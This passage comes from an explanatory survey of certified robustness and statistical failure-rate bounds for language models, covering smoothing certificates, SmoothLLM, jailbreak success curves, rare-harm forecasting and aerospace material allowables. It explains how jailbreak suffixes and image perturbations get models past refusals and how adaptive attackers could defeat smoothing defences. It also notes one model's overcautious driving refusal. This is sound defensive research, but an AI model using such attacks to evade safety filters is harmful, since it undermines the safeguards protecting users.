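The majority is therefore safe if the original text's vote share, minus $\Delta$, is above 50%. For a text of 20 words of which two change, the requirements are:

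| Words kept in each copy | Copies that show a changed word | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.5% | More than 69.5% |
| 5 | 44.7% | More than 94.7% |
| 6 | 52.1% | Impossible |
| 10 | 76.3% | Impossible |

With ten words visible, the classifier receives half of the text, but no vote is large enough for a certificate. With two words visible, a 70% majority is enough, but those words may carry little information about the text. If only one word changes, $\Delta$ is $k/h$, so the system has to hide more than half of the words to certify anything.

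Some tasks can't be done from so few words. The train problem has 14 words, counting each time as one, so the system may keep at most six. Only 16% of such copies contain both 14:10 and 16:45, and no model can work out the journey from the others. A certificate ought to cover one-word changes such as replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter…". But that instruction has eight words, and the system would have to guess the task from three of them, chosen at random.

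Masking works better when many words point to the same answer, as in a long film review. *CERT-ED* (2024) reports results for IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words. An ordinary classifier labelled 93.5% of them correctly as positive or negative. With 90% of the words masked, accuracy was 86.9% and the median certificate covered two changed words. With 95% masked, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. *CERT-ED*'s own method deletes words instead of masking them. With 95% deleted, accuracy was 85.6% and the median certificate covered three edits.

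Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in a set of news articles against any change of five words, and more than half of a set of short film reviews against any change of two. A tighter formula accounts for part of this result. A class can lose a vote only on a copy where it had one, so they multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of votes the class had among the copies that show a word the attacker will replace. Without $\beta$, a vote share of 92% is too low for a certificate in the five-word row of the table. If $\beta$ is also 92%, the guaranteed share is 0.92 − 0.92 × 0.447 = 0.509, which is just enough.

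The tester doesn't know which words an attacker will choose, so can't know $\beta$ exactly. According to *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Zeng and colleagues approximate it by the overall vote share. This is reasonable for typical words, but an attacker would probably replace the most telling ones, such as "wonderful" in a review. The class gets more votes than average when those words are visible, so the approximation is too low for them, and the certificate may cover more than the proof supports. Setting $\beta$ to 1, as in Levine and Feizi's formula, avoids the problem but gives smaller radii.

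Classifiers of this kind usually train on masked texts first, which is expensive or impossible with a large language model. Zhang and colleagues instead had the model fill in the gaps before it answered. With Alpaca, an early open model, accuracy on short film reviews was 89% without masking, 84% with masking, and 90% when the model first filled in the gaps. The certificates also improved, but each copy required two calls to the model. When few words remained, Alpaca guessed the missing ones poorly, so they removed the masks and had it classify what was left.

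### Certifying a safety filter

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to filters that detect harmful requests. The researchers turned GPT-4o and three smaller models into filters by changing the models' instructions, then certified them on 50 harmful requests, using a million samples for each request. The average certificate for GPT-4o covered 2.02 changed tokens when each token had a 10% chance of being replaced at random, and 2.00 when tokens were masked instead of replaced.

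Chen and colleagues could hide just 10% of the text, rather than more than half as the rule requires, because their filter does not need a majority of votes. It blocks a request if the average score over the altered copies is at least 0.0046%, roughly one flagged copy in 22,000.

This threshold determines the result. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, all of them are masked in a share $0.1^d$ of copies, and only those copies are sure to look the same as before. If the filter flags a share $p_A$ of the original request's copies, the share after the attack is at least

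$$p_A-(1-0.1^d).$$

For two changed tokens and a $p_A$ of 99.5%, that leaves 0.5%, which is above the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, even one changed token would require a $p_A$ of 100%, which no sample can prove. In six representative tests, raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduced the average radius to zero.

With such a low threshold, a filter that gives each copy a yes-or-no verdict needs tens of thousands of copies of every request to distinguish a flag rate of one in 22,000 from zero. The filter could also block many harmless requests, since a single wrongly flagged copy might be enough to block one. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary prompts, but they did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set.

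### From free text to a yes-or-no verdict

Unlike a filter, which returns a class, a chatbot writes text. If every different text counted as a separate class, hardly any two copies would get the same answer and there would be no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a judge model, which can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted actions, or group it with answers that mean the same thing. The usual theorem then applies to the labels.

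The researchers tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images, and used Gemma 2 to judge its answers. An attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers added noise to the image, left the request unchanged, and checked whether most answers were harmless. One of the prompts they plotted got no certificate because the model's answers to it were mostly harmful.

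The method ran fairly quickly on four graphics processors, taking 2.8 seconds for 100 samples and about 38 seconds for 1,000. The average radius with 100 samples was around 60% of that with 1,000. But these certificates cover only changes to the image. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the wording for future work and describe the choice of noise for prompts as an open problem.

The judge can be wrong, so the share of answers it calls harmless, $q$, may differ from the true share $p$. If it mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often, at a rate $\epsilon$, then

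$$q=p(1-\epsilon)+(1-p)\epsilon,\qquad p=\frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

For example, if the lower bound on $q$ is 90% and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.85/0.90, or 94.4%. The correction raises the bound whenever $q$ is above 50%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a tester who doesn't know the error rate can safely use $q$ itself, as long as the rate is below 50%.

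That conclusion depends on the errors being equal in both directions. Suppose a judge never mislabels a harmless answer but misses 20% of the harmful ones. If 44% of the answers are really harmless, the judge will label 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.56, or about 55%, as harmless. With enough samples, the system will certify the majority as harmless although most of the answers are harmful, even though the judge's overall error rate is only 11%. A developer therefore needs separate error rates for harmful and harmless answers, measured on answers like the ones an attack would produce.

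### SmoothLLM's certificate

Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They designed it for jailbreaks that add a string of characters, called a suffix, after the request. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly replaces some of the characters in each, and collects the model's responses. A judge classifies each response as jailbroken or not, and the system returns a response from the majority class.

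Its certificate is of a different kind from the ones above. It gives the probability that the random changes will defeat a particular attack, and it relies on an assumption about that attack. The original assumption was that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It declined gradually and levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they describe the success rate after $i$ changed characters as

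$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i}+0.013.$$

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one: after $k$ or more changes, the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If SmoothLLM alters $M$ of a prompt's $m$ characters, and $m_S$ of the $m$ belong to the suffix, the chance $\alpha$ that one altered copy defeats the attack is at least

$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

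The sum is the probability that at least $k$ of the altered characters fall in the suffix. The attack gets through only if more than half of the $N$ copies still produce a jailbreak, which has the probability

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds})=\sum_{j>N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}.$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, an organisation wants to block at least 95% of attacks and accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 5%. On the curve, the success rate drops below 5% after 5.49 changes, so $k$ is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters 24. The chance that at least six of the 24 fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. Three copies then have at least a 98.6% chance of blocking the attack, and ten copies at least a 99.998% chance. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten, although three meet the target. With three copies,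 the new assumption allows a 1.4% chance of a successful attack, ten times the 0.14% under the original assumption.

These figures depend on several further assumptions, and the weakest concerns the voting. The formula treats the copies as independent votes that all have the same chance $\alpha$ of defeating the attack. That is reasonable for copies of a single prompt if $\alpha$ is specific to that prompt, but the fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts. Suppose 5% of these prompts still work however their characters are changed, and the rest always fail after six changes. The average success rate is then 5%, as in the example. Voting would stop almost all of the fragile prompts but none of the robust ones, however many copies the system used. It would block about 95% of attack prompts instead of 99.998%, and the failure rate would be more than 2,000 times what the certificate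 implies. An attacker would only have to find one robust prompt and could then reuse it.

The curve also has to match the attack, the model and the way of altering characters. When SmoothLLM changed a single block of neighbouring characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted success rate was $0.165\,e^{-0.112\,i}+0.043$. Bringing this below 5% would take 28 changes, but SmoothLLM makes only 24, so the same $\varepsilon$ would give no certificate. Jailbreaks that rely on the meaning of the text rather than an exact string of characters were harder to disrupt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their curves may not apply to other models, and advise developers to fit new ones for the threats they expect.

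Finally, the certificate assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes or adjust the prompt in response to them. An attacker who knows how SmoothLLM works could still choose prompts that work even when some characters are changed, and a curve fitted to older attacks would then overstate the protection.

### Constant answers and correct ones

Even a sound radius guarantees only that the answer stays the same within it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a wrong answer can also be certified. A certificate also doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the input. If one has, the certificate may apply to the answer the attacker produced.

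With text, it can even be wrong to require a constant answer. Changing 16:45 to 16:54 in the train problem replaces only one word but changes the right answer. A certificate for one changed word would guarantee that the system kept giving the old answer. Zeng and colleagues exclude such cases by definition and say that people must judge whether a change alters the meaning. But the masking formula counts only changed words, so the certified region still contains these cases.

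To estimate how much this matters for harmful requests, Chen and colleagues marked the fewest tokens in each request whose removal would make it harmless. On average, a request was sure to stay harmful only up to 2.12 changes. GPT-4o's certificate of about two tokens is already close to that limit, and a much larger one would mean blocking some requests that had become harmless. Longer texts allow larger certificates. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 changes, while the best certificate for a filter based on Llama 3 reached only 6.8.

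Most rewordings that keep the meaning lie far outside the certified radius. For example, the rewording "A train that departs at 14:10 gets in at 16:45. What is the travel time?" replaces more words than any of these certificates allow. The masking certificates don't even cover adding "please" at the beginning, because they compare texts of equal length, word by word. The typing errors that Romanou and colleagues used were also far too frequent for the certificates to cover. Certificates for changes of a few words or characters therefore give almost no information about the paraphrases and messy prompts in the earlier studies.

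Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that even a partial guarantee improves security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead developers to neglect other protections. A carefully worded claim would reduce that risk. For example, Chen and colleagues' result supports the claim that, with 99% confidence after accounting for sampling error, a particular smoothed filter will still block a particular request if any two of its tokens change.

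Such a claim holds only for the smoothed filter. The certificate covers the vote over altered copies, with the same noise, threshold and judge as in the test. The underlying model can be as sensitive to wording as before. Because smoothing multiplies the computation needed for every answer, a developer may be tempted to certify the smoothed version and release the ordinary one, which the certificate would not cover.

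## Bounding the failure rate over a specified set of prompts

Statistical certification can cover the paraphrases and messy prompts that a smoothing certificate does not, but its guarantee is weaker. A tester shows only that a system probably fails on at most a stated share of prompts drawn at random from a specified distribution.

### From a count of failures to a bound

The procedure has four steps:

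1. Write down a random procedure for generating prompts. This defines the distribution.
2. Draw $n$ prompts independently and collect the system's response to each.
3. Have a judge mark every response as acceptable or not, and count the failures, $k$.
4. Calculate the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this count.

The usual method for step 4 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The upper bound $p_U$ solves

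$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

The upper bound $p_U$ is the failure rate at which a test would produce $k$ or fewer failures only 5% of the time. The formula uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve, so it works for small samples and rare failures. Over many such tests, the bound falls below the true rate at most one time in 20. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side.

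With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$, which gives $p_U\approx3/n$. The number of prompts needed therefore grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

| Upper bound at 95% confidence | Prompts needed with no failures | Prompts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| One in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

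Small tests support only modest claims, even when they find no failures. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports no failures in a test of 41 cases and none in another of 22, which gave upper bounds on the failure rate of 7% and 13%.

A tester who certifies the best of several versions of a system has to correct for multiple tests, as with the permutation test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this correction to safety filters. With 20 candidate prompts, bounding the filter's miss rate at 1% takes about 600 attacks with no misses, compared with 300 for a single prompt.

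### Lumos and the certifiers before it

Step 1 takes much of the work, and *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for it. A Lumos program stores the possible scenarios as a graph, picks part of the graph at random and turns it into a prompt using a template. It then runs the model, calls the judge, and repeats this until it has enough results for a Clopper-Pearson interval.

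Earlier certifiers each covered one kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues certified the safety of whole conversations, using a graph that links harmful questions with similar meanings. A random walk through the graph picks, for example, three different questions, and the model answers them in turn, seeing the conversation so far. The conversation passes only if the judge accepts every answer. A more aggressive version picks a next question closer to the harmful goal if the model complied and further from it if the model refused.

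Chaudhary's group built two certifiers, one for bias and one for reading comprehension. The bias certifier puts the same random jailbreak text before two prompts that differ only in a detail such as "male engineer" or "female engineer", and a classifier checks whether the model treats both people alike. The reading certifier uses a database of medical facts to build questions, such as which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for patients with another. Yeon and colleagues certified whether AI agents choose the right tools.

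Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos on simulated driving scenes, with two older open models that answer questions about images. They ran 200 scenes for each combination and calculated 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava-1.5-7B | 89% to 96% | 50% to 62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78% to 88% | 3% to 10% |
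| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava-1.5-7B | 19% to 30% | 58% to 71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49% to 61% | 79% to 90% |

The road was clear in every right-turn scene, so the correct answer was always yes, and a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%. The researchers describe Qwen's result in the rain as a critical safety failure, but in the example they show, Qwen advised against turning because of poor visibility, which is excessive caution. Llava's answers about stopping are more worrying. In clear weather they were right less than half the time, and in one scene Llava said the road was clear when there was a barrier straight ahead.

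These intervals are valid only if results from different conversations are independent and come from the same distribution, though turns within a conversation can depend on each other. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the judge and other tools keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test. If a provider updated its model halfway through, the results would no longer come from the same distribution.

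The bound also applies only to the distribution in step 1, so a claim about failures in use requires prompts that follow the system's operational profile. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) used a science test to set confidence thresholds above which a model could answer without human help, aiming to keep errors below 20%. On a different test, TruthfulQA, errors at the same thresholds exceeded that limit by up to 30.6 percentage points.

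### BEAVER: all the answers to one prompt

Most of these certifiers examine one response to each prompt, so they may miss a harmful response that the model gives only occasionally. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total probability of acceptable responses to a single prompt, and does so without random sampling.

It starts from an empty response, with bounds of 0 and 1. At each step, it takes the most probable response it hasn't yet resolved. If the response is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is complete, a fixed rule or classifier marks it as acceptable or not. The bounds at any point are

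$$P_{\text{lower}}=\text{probability of responses marked acceptable},$$

$$P_{\text{upper}}=1-\text{probability of responses marked unacceptable}.$$

Suppose the program has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.15. The true probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.60 and 0.85, whatever the remaining responses contain. These bounds have no confidence level because they don't depend on random sampling.

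Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if a model's probability of giving an acceptable response is below 90%, and safe otherwise. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. When the task was to continue toxic text, 54 prompts were risky for Qwen3-4B, 142 were safe, and 104 were undecided. For Gemma-3-12B, 281 were risky and one was safe.

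BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a rival method based on sampling. But the rival also had to produce bounds without a confidence level, which uses samples inefficiently. If the true probability of an acceptable response is 30%, ten samples will typically contain about three acceptable ones. A result that low would occur only about once in 100,000 tests if the true probability were 90%. A tester who accepts a small chance of error can therefore identify the worst prompts with very few samples.

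The method is also unsuited to proving that failures are extremely rare. To show that a model fails on a prompt less than once in 10,000 times, the program would have to resolve all but 0.01% of the probability. In the toxicity test, the average bounds for Gemma were 3% and 32%, which left 29% unresolved. The responses in that test had at most 32 tokens, and allowing longer ones would add far more possibilities to check. BEAVER also requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model that returns only text.

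One can combine the two approaches by running BEAVER on a random sample of prompts and calculating a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that are risky. In a test with adversarial instructions, Wadhwa and colleagues found with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts were risky, meaning the model had more than a 10% chance of giving an email address from a leaked collection.

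The result also depends on the settings for generating text. In a similar privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to bound Qwen3-4B's average probability of protecting the address, over all possible responses, between 52% and 76%. With one response per prompt at the model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. A certificate therefore has to specify the settings as well as the model and the prompts.

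### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument that testing can't establish very low failure rates for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered rates such as one failure in a billion hours, a common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running several independently written programs and taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem, because the estimated failure rate then depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently, and checking that would take just as much testing.

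Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If a program has run for $t$ hours without failing, and the tester had no strong beliefs about it beforehand, the probability that it will run for another $s$ hours is roughly

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only about 50%. Someone who believes it will run for a million hours must have other grounds, such as knowledge of how it was designed.

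Language models are easier to test in one respect, because thousands of copies can run at once. Three million prompts at one cent each would cost $30,000. But a widely used model may receive a billion prompts a day, and a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. A tester would need three years' worth of traffic without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures is below one a year. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the results would not automatically apply to the new one.

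If the judge misses half of all failures, a test in which it finds none needs twice as many prompts to establish the same bound. People can review the failures it reports to rule out false alarms, but the results don't show which failures it missed.

Very different levels of risk can also produce the same clean result. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample will almost always contain no failures whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

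### What grouped prompts are worth

All these numbers assume independent prompts, and rewrites of the same seed prompt are not independent. For groups of $m$ prompts whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 10,000 prompts in 100 groups and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 10,000/10.9, or about 917. If none of the prompts causes a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 0.33%, compared with 0.03% if the prompts were independent. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it gives only an approximate bound for rare failures. Adding more rewrites to each group would hardly help, because with 100 groups and this correlation the effective size cannot exceed 1,000. Using 200 groups of 50 rewrites would raise it to about 1,700 with the same number of prompts.

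A test without failures provides no data for estimating the correlation. The tester has to estimate it from another test or assume the worst case, in which all the prompts in a group succeed or fail together. Under that assumption, the 10,000 prompts count as 100, and the upper bound is 3%.

Whether grouping matters depends on the claim. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts for each task at random from combinations of adversarial instructions and either 32 or 50 basic requests. Their intervals are valid for that set of combinations. For a claim about other requests, the 300 prompts would contain at most 50 independent examples, one per basic request.

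### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

To get below the limit of about $3/n$, a tester has to add an assumption. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that the riskiest prompts follow a regular pattern. For each prompt they estimate an elicitation probability, $p$, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. Even a prompt that the model refuses almost every time may have a $p$ of one in a million. They convert this to a score,

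$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

and fit a straight line between the scores of the ten riskiest prompts and the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as risky. The line is then extended to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a $p$ of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 0.1% have a $p$ of at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, so it predicts a $p$ of about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

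Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest $p$ among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

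Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses other texts that give the same instructions. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold for attackers who adapt to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful response, as marked by a judge model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled at random, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

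Drawing so many samples takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They drew responses from an altered model that produces harmful responses more often, and weighted each response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works only if the altered model can produce every kind of harmful response that the real one can, and it requires access to the model's weights.

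Ordinary rewording had a large effect on these probabilities. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewrites. Grok-3 generated the rewrites, which were not designed to get past Phi-4's safeguards. A very low failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate for another.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest risk among new prompts, and their forecasts closely matched the results. Their 7,725 prompts were 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the prompts to the forecast and 70% to the check, so almost every request would have had rewrites in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence about new requests.

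Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events, using models small enough that they could check their estimates. They estimated how often transformers with one, two or four layers, when given random text, would assign the highest probability to a particular next token. The true rates, which they found by running each model about four billion times, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

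Importance sampling, here with inputs chosen to make the token more likely, gave the best estimates, but it needs a known input distribution and has to find inputs that produce the token. The next best method extrapolates from the model's internal activations. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 runs yield about four billion artificial examples. It doesn't have to find a real failure, but it assumes the two parts vary independently.

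*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero, while the activation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event could be nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. It was often more accurate, but it relies on a fitted model of the activations. When they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety test might, the activation method could still score better. All these experiments used tiny models and single tokens, so they don't show that the methods would work on a current chatbot.

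### Prediction sets that allow for paraphrases

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than bounding how often a model's single answer is wrong. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to reworded multiple-choice questions.

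The method paraphrases each question several times, estimates the probability of every option for each paraphrase, and averages the results. An option's score is 1 minus its average probability. Given 999 calibration questions with known answers, the method sorts the scores of the correct options and takes the 900th lowest as the threshold. For a new question, it returns every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, the score of the new question's correct option is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the option is returned.

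Exchangeability fails if the calibration questions have their original wording and only the new ones are reworded. Xin and colleagues prove that their method still works in this case if paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same distribution of texts as paraphrasing the original. A rewriter that keeps most of the words it receives would break this condition, because its second round of paraphrases would stay close to the first.

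When only the test questions were reworded, the method's sets for Qwen3-8B contained the right answer 92% to 96% of the time on five benchmarks, above the 90% target. The sets included an average of 1.0 to 2.3 of the six options. A simpler method that averaged the model's own probabilities over paraphrases achieved only 85% to 88%. However, a language model wrote the rewordings, and users' prompts could differ more from the calibration questions than these rewordings did.

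Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all questions. If 10% of questions are badly worded, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of the clear questions and only 45% of the badly worded ones, and still reach 90% overall.

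## How engineers turn scatter in material strength into design values

Aircraft engineers have used statistical bounds on material strength for decades. They can't break a finished wing to find out how strong its metal is, so they break small samples of the same material, called coupons, and base the design on the results. The calculation is short, and most of the work goes into making sure the material in the aircraft matches what they tested in the laboratory.

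### The two required levels

Under section 25.613 of the US rule for large aircraft (current eCFR text), the strength value engineers may use depends on what would happen if a part broke. If a single member carries the load and its failure would make the component lose structural integrity, engineers must use a strength that the material reaches with "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence". If other members would safely take over the load, 90% probability with 95% confidence is enough.

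A strength calculated this way is a tolerance bound. At least 99% of the material should be stronger than the bound, with 95% confidence. This means that if many laboratories each tested their own sample and calculated a bound, about 95% of them would get a value that at least 99% of the material exceeds.

Engineers call the 99% value A-basis and the 90% value B-basis, after the columns of old military handbooks. The regulations used to require the A or B values from those handbooks. A 1990 amendment required the two probability levels instead and did not specify a statistical method, according to *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Most engineers still look the values up in a handbook. The main one for metals now covers more than 400 material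 specifications, according to *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024), a brochure from Battelle, the research organisation that compiles the handbook.

### From 30 coupons to one number

Suppose 30 test pieces of an alloy break at an average stress of 500 megapascals (MPa), with a standard deviation of 15 MPa. If the alloy's strength follows a bell curve with exactly this mean and standard deviation, 99% of the material is stronger than 500 − 2.326 × 15 = 465 MPa. But another 30 test pieces would have given a slightly different mean and standard deviation. Engineers who ignored this variation between samples would set the design value too high about half the time.

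They therefore subtract a larger multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\text{basis value}=\bar x-k\,s,$$

where $\bar x$ is the coupons' mean and $s$ their standard deviation. The tolerance factor $k$ is the number that satisfies

$$\Pr(\bar x-k\,s\le\mu-z\,\sigma)=0.95.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the true mean and standard deviation, which nobody knows, and $z$ is 2.326 for A-basis and 1.282 for B-basis. Castillo (2026), in *Stratasys Inc. Additively Manufactured Antero(R) 840CN03 Material Allowables Statistical Analysis Report*, gives approximations that work for 16 or more coupons:

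$$k_A\approx2.326+e^{\,1.34-0.522\ln n+3.87/n},\qquad k_B\approx1.282+e^{\,0.958-0.520\ln n+3.19/n}.$$

For the alloy, these give:

| Coupons | A-basis factor | A-basis value | B-basis factor | B-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.06 | 454 MPa | 1.78 | 473 MPa |
| 100 | 2.68 | 460 MPa | 1.53 | 477 MPa |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | 465 MPa | 1.28 | 481 MPa |

The 70 extra coupons in the second row raise the A-basis value by only 6 MPa, but they help engineers check whether the strengths follow a bell curve. A sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing nothing from the weakest 1% of the material, so the 454 MPa depends heavily on the assumed curve. Rubadue (2015), in *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties*, warns that metal strengths are not normally distributed and that it takes at least 100 tests to judge how lopsided their distribution is. The metals handbook therefore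 requires 100 tests from ten heats (separate melts of the metal) and ten lots for a published A-basis value.

### Doing without the bell curve

With 299 coupons, engineers don't have to assume a particular distribution, because they can use the strength of the weakest coupon as the A-basis value. The same arithmetic shows that it takes 299 prompts without a failure to bound a failure rate at 1%. With 473 coupons, they can use the second weakest. A B-basis value takes only 29 coupons, so the alloy's 30 are enough. If the weakest of them broke at 469 MPa, that would be the B-basis value, slightly below the 473 MPa from the bell curve.

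The Hanson-Koopmans method is a compromise for small samples. It assumes only that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave, which holds for many common distributions. For 30 coupons, the A-basis value is

$$x_{\max}\left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x_{\max}}\right)^{1.97}.$$

If the strongest coupon broke at 531 MPa and the weakest at 469 MPa, this gives a design value of 416 MPa, which is 38 MPa lower than the 454 MPa calculated by assuming a bell curve.

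All these methods treat the coupons as independent draws from one population. That is often wrong, because coupons from the same batch tend to resemble each other.

### A printed polymer from six workshops

Castillo's report shows how much batches can matter. It covers a plastic with added carbon nanotubes, which manufacturers use to 3D-print aircraft parts. Six organisations, including Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Blue Origin, printed the coupons. *Additively Manufactured Antero(R) 840CN03 and Stratasys Inc. Fortus 900TM Machine Material Qualification* (John, 2026) describes the standard design, which uses 32 coupons for each test condition, eight from each of four batches of material. Each batch's eight coupons are divided between two machines or print runs.

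Before calculating a basis value, the analyst tests whether the batches could have come from the same population. For tensile strength, the batches failed this test in 12 of the 16 combinations of print direction and test condition that had several batches. The analyst then separates the variation between batches from the variation within them, much as a generalizability study separates wordings from items. As the batches differ more, the B-basis factor rises from 1.76, the value for 32 independent coupons, toward 4.16, the value for four.

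The effect is large for coupons printed upright, in which the load pulls the layers apart:

| Test condition | Mean strength | Standard deviation | B-basis, treating all 32 coupons as independent | B-basis, allowing for batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −71 °C | 57.0 MPa | 7.6 MPa | 43.7 MPa | 31.3 MPa |
| 21 °C | 53.8 MPa | 6.1 MPa | 43.2 MPa | No adjustment needed |
| 121 °C | 40.4 MPa | 2.0 MPa | 36.9 MPa | 34.2 MPa |
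| 82 °C, damp | 50.4 MPa | 4.6 MPa | 42.3 MPa | 32.3 MPa |

Another test gave more extreme results. Coupons printed flat began to deform permanently under compression at an average of 80 MPa, and even the weakest withstood 64 MPa. After the adjustment for batches, the B-basis figure was 30 MPa and the A-basis figure was zero. The A-basis figure was zero because four batches are too few to rule out a much worse fifth one, not because the plastic has no strength.

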